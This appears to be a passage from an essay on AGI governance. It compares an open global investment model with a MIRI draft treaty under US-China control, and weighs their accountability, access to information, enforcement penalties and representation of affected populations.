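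*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes a way to share the benefits of AGI without merging the developers. Companies would continue to build AI under government rules, and people and institutions around the world would buy shares in those companies. This would be quicker to arrange than a new international organisation, which matters if AGI is close. But foreign shareholders would get money and little control, as would a public fund that holds AI shares.

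### Putting the five questions to international bodies

The MIRI draft would make one official, the Director-General of the technical body, responsible for carrying out the treaty. The Director-General answers to the United States and China, which make the appointment and can revoke it. Under the treaty, the two governments answer to no one else. They must invite all members to a conference every three years, but they do not have to adopt any recommendation.

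The two governments would have better information than any national regulator has now, including registers of chips, training code and inspection reports. The technical body would have to tell them everything it learned, while other members might get only a summary of its tests. In a joint project, the founders would know what their own data centres were doing but would still need inspectors to detect secret ones elsewhere.

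Penalties would fall mainly on weaker countries. The council could take chips from Brazil, but it could not punish the United States or China unless that country agreed. Partners in an American-led project could shut down the data centres, withhold equipment or leave. These steps are drastic and would be no use against a series of small bad decisions.

Neither design would represent most of the people affected. Americans can vote out their government, but Chinese citizens cannot, and a worker in Nairobi has no vote in either country. As a partial remedy, an AI council could have some elected members, just as the IAEA's members elect 22 of the 35 countries on its board. The elected members could read inspection reports, question the Director-General and request inspections, but could not veto the limits. Kenya could then win a seat, though the worker would still depend on the Kenyan government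 to raise their concerns.
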